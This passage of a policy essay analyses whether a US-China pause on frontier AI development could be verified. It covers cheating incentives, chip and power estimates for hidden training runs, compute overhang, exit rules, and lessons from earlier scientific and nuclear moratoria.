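A country that expects its rival to pause should now pause too. If it is certain that its rival will cheat, it should still cheat, but gains only 0.1 by doing so. With these scores, the United States should pause if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that China will. Good verification makes an agreement much less risky to try, but does not produce one.

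How reliable verification must be depends on how much each government thinks it could gain by cheating. If a lone lead is worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 78%. China might also score a joint pause at only 2, since a freeze would preserve the American lead. If a lone lead were worth 4, the United States would then need a better than two-thirds chance of catching China. A government that expected to lose control of any superintelligence it built would score a lone lead below 3, the value of a joint pause, and would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore reduce how much inspection a pause needs.

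Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, doubts that governments will see it that way. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that states increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, so neither side would accept a freeze it could not verify. He recommends restraints that benefit a country whatever its rival does. For example, a commander has good reason to require human approval before a weapon kills, because a system that escalates by itself endangers its owner. Both sides also benefit from a hotline that helps prevent a war neither wants.

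### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced mostly restraints of this kind. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and officials then planned the first AI talks between the two governments since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September the two countries announced a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) said in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November.

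The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese company, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which refers to "super intelligence", and the Chinese one, which refers to "AI". The two terms mean much the same thing here, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

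Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

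None of these agreements limits training, counts chips or lets inspectors into a data centre. Trump has shown little interest in a slowdown. In September he played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to give up an advantage to China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Garekar judged serious global cooperation unlikely before a major incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

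Amodei now supports a verifiable global freeze that includes China, a slight shift from his November essay, which called a pause undesirable and infeasible. On 6 December he wrote that such a freeze was very unlikely, and even less likely to last long, "but we should try", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he thinks it more likely that democracies would slow down while using export controls and better security to hold China back, and that China would limit its own AI because the technology could threaten the Communist Party's rule. This would require less trust than a treaty, since each side would act for its own reasons. But export controls have mixed effects on the chance of a treaty, because they reduce what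 China could gain by cheating but also give it less reason to accept a freeze that leaves it behind.

China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a pause, which leaves room for negotiation. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework to keep AI under control, The News International reported.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would be most likely to find large training runs, because these need many chips and a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips and how much power a developer would have to hide for a run of a given size.

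| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 34,000 American homes |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 3,400 homes |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 340 homes |

Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment for the largest training run, and grid operators would notice its demand for power. The smallest run would fit in part of an ordinary office building. Newer chips do more work per watt, so all three runs will become easier to hide.

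The calculation also helps explain why MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's upper limit.

A data centre's power use cannot show what its chips are doing. During a pause, people would keep using existing models, so a large data centre could legitimately run at full power. Inspectors would have to go inside or obtain reliable records from the chips.

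In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how developers use their AI chips. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check that the saved weights matched a run the developer had declared. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips were secretly doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

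This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need an inventory. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, and inspectors could compare factory and sales records with the chips they find. Even a small gap would matter. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and the inventory missed 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. They would use about 140 megawatts, so satellites or grid operators might detect them even though the inventory had not, but their owner could try to hide them by spreading them over many sites.

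Amir argues that inspectors can examine a nuclear centrifuge but not an AI model, because AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world economy. He is right about the algorithms and talent, but chips are much more like centrifuges, since they are physical objects that few factories can make. However, China's own production makes chips harder to count. Amir notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei's phones.

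### What inspectors would miss

A researcher can find a better training method with a few hundred chips, or sometimes with a pen and paper. The improvement would let later models learn more from the same amount of computing, and the laboratory could keep it secret. Post-training is also easier to hide than pre-training because it usually takes less computing.

It would be even harder to tell whether a company was using an existing model to do AI research. A data centre running 10,000 agents for customers looks much the same from outside as one running 10,000 agents that design the next model. Inspectors would have to examine what the agents were working on, which would expose customers' private work and the company's secrets. A limit on total computing use would avoid that problem but would also restrict hospitals, schools and other ordinary users.

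A small pause requested in 2026 illustrates the difficulty of checking compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to stop this work, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether all of them did. The request concerned only a few American companies, all in close contact with the government. A treaty partner in another country would have much less information with which to check compliance.

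### How long the tools would take

In 2023 David Manheim judged that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, "much less enforce" it. In *What's in a Pause?* he proposed that governments start by registering large models and their training runs. He also wanted every country to pass a law that, from 2025, would automatically ban the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. The date was meant to give governments a deadline for creating the regulator, but no such regulator existed by the end of 2025.

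Some things have improved since then. Several companies now let in outside evaluators, whom Amodei calls the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for international coordination to develop tools that could confirm a slowdown was happening, according to Fortune (2026). The largest training runs also need bigger and more conspicuous data centres than they did in 2023.

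Other changes have made monitoring harder. There are many more chips to count, and AI does a growing share of the research that inspectors would struggle to see. Manheim's judgement therefore still holds for a pause that covers algorithms and research by AI systems. It is weaker for a halt to the largest training runs. A few hundred inspectors could probably monitor that halt without new technology if they had full access to the main data centres, which neither government has offered.

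Less intrusive checks need better tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that testing and installing these tools will take substantial time, which governments may not have if they start after a catastrophe. Some steps have to happen in sequence, so extra money cannot speed them up much. Brundage and colleagues' optimistic date for AAL-4 audits, the grade meant for treaties, was late 2027, almost two years after they wrote.

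Governments would then have to get the tools into enough chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip contained a secure recorder, the new chips would provide 60% of the world's AI computing power after just one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84% after two (1 − 1/2.5²). But the other 16% would come from all the AI chips that exist today, which inspectors would still have to find and watch.

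### What would build up during a pause

The same growth creates an overhang problem. Suppose all large training runs stop for two years but chip sales keep growing as before. Each quarter's sales would then provide about six times (2.5 × 2.5) as much computing power as at the start. If growth had been steady, the total stock would also be about six times as large.

Algorithms could improve too. If they became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, each chip would do as much after two years as nine do today. Developers would then have about 56 times as much effective computing power (6.25 × 9).

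A cap on chip production would reduce the jump considerably.

| Chip sales during a two-year pause | Quarterly sales at the end | Total stock at the end | Stock adjusted for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.25 times today's | 6.25 times | 56 times |
| Stay at today's rate | Same as today's | 2.8 times | 25 times |
| Stop | None | Same as today's | 9 times |

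Even the largest figure is no higher than developers would reach in two years without a pause, but without a pause they would reach it gradually. If a company releases a model every two months, effective computing power grows about 1.4-fold from one model to the next, and evaluators have a chance to notice new dangers at each step. After the pause, a developer could try to make all twelve steps' worth of growth in a single model.

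The jump would probably be smaller in practice. Investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train better models, and engineers would need months to get a much larger run working. MIRI wants a ban on research into better algorithms, which would remove the ninefold gain in the last column if governments could enforce it. The encryption case suggests that enforcement would be very difficult.

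A cap on chips would also slow the replacement of old chips with ones that inspectors can monitor. If sales stayed at today's rate, chips with secure recorders would provide about 65% of computing power after two years instead of 84%. If sales stopped, these chips would provide none. Governments might therefore do better to let companies replace old chips but require them to destroy an equal amount of computing power.

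Overhang also makes cheating more tempting. A country that broke a pause after two years of growing chip sales could train a far more powerful model than one that broke it in the first month. In the game above, this raises the value of being the only country in the lead, so verification would have to keep improving for the agreement to last.

Governments could release the overhang gradually, for example by letting the largest permitted training run double in effective size every six months, with tests after each step. A 56-fold overhang would then take almost three years to use up, and a ninefold one about 19 months. This would restore the chance to learn between models, but governments would have to keep enforcing limits for years after the pause officially ended. They could also avoid a sudden restart by letting a single international laboratory continue the most advanced work under supervision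 while everyone else stays below the limit, but rival governments would have to agree on who ran it.

### Who decides when it is safe to resume

The Sanders and Casar bill has the easiest exit condition to check, since anyone can see whether the new regulator is open and has published its rules. PauseAI and MIRI instead want evidence that developers can make the next systems safe. Manheim would have experts relax the rules for one type of system at a time, as they become confident that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also requires strong public support, which pollsters could measure, although the result might depend on how they word the question.

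All the conditions about safety require evaluators. For MIRI's suggestion of a years-long record of solving alignment problems, for example, somebody would have to decide which problems count, test the solutions on real models, and judge whether they would work on stronger ones. The last judgement is the hardest to make during a pause. Karnofsky's small steps would help, provided no single step was large enough to cause a catastrophe.

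The voting rule also affects how easily a pause can end. Under MIRI's treaty, restarting development would need the unanimous consent of the countries on its council. Suppose the United States and China would each approve a safe restart 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If they judged independently, they would both approve 64% of safe restarts and 4% of unsafe ones. Supporters of a long pause would probably accept blocking more safe restarts in order to block more unsafe ones.

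In reality, both governments might rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes, so the protection would be weaker than 4% suggests. Either country could also withhold its consent until it got something unrelated, such as a better trade deal. A fixed end date would prevent this, but it would let development resume even if nobody had solved the safety problem.

### How three earlier moratoria ended

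Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before, and the results depended heavily on who could check it and what replaced the pause.

| Moratorium | What stopped | Length | Who checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–1975 | Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | About 7 months | No formal inspectors | Scientists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar |
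| American virus research, 2014–2017 | New federal funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | 3 years and 2 months | The agencies that gave the grants | The government adopted a new review process |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | American, British and Soviet tests | Almost 3 years | Each country's own instruments | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

The gene-splicing moratorium began in July 1974, when a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, American health officials made similar rules compulsory for the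 scientists they funded. They relaxed the rules later, as experience showed the work was safer than many had feared.

This is the most encouraging precedent for a pause with a planned exit. But the field was small, most of the scientists depended on public grants, and few companies were yet trying to sell the results. AI companies have much more to lose by stopping.

The American pause on virus funding applied to experiments that officials expected to make certain viruses more harmful or easier to spread between mammals. The government could enforce it by withholding money, but this gave it no control over privately funded or foreign work. During the pause, an advisory board studied the risks and benefits. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new system for reviewing proposals for dangerous experiments before funding them, although scientists still disagreed about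 how risky the experiments were.

One grant during that pause worked much like a conditional pause in AI would. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed a research organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, to continue some work on coronaviruses. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop the experiment and tell the NIH. Although this threshold was clear, the NIH relied on EcoHealth to report crossing it. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

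The nuclear testing moratorium is the closest parallel to a pause between rival powers. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a network of about 170 monitoring stations on land, but governments never built it. They relied instead on their own instruments, which could detect large explosions but might miss small ones underground. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960.

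The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. Having prepared in secret, it carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States learned of the first test almost immediately and began testing underground two weeks later, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. It had been watching for explosions, which were easy to detect, and had missed the preparations. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors watched for large training runs while one side secretly accumulated chips and better algorithms.

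The three nuclear powers eventually reached a lasting agreement in 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside the testing country. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow for underground tests, so those stayed legal and the arms race continued through them. An AI treaty that covered only the largest training runs would likewise be easier to check because those runs are easier to detect from outside, but developers could still seek progress through smaller runs and better algorithms.
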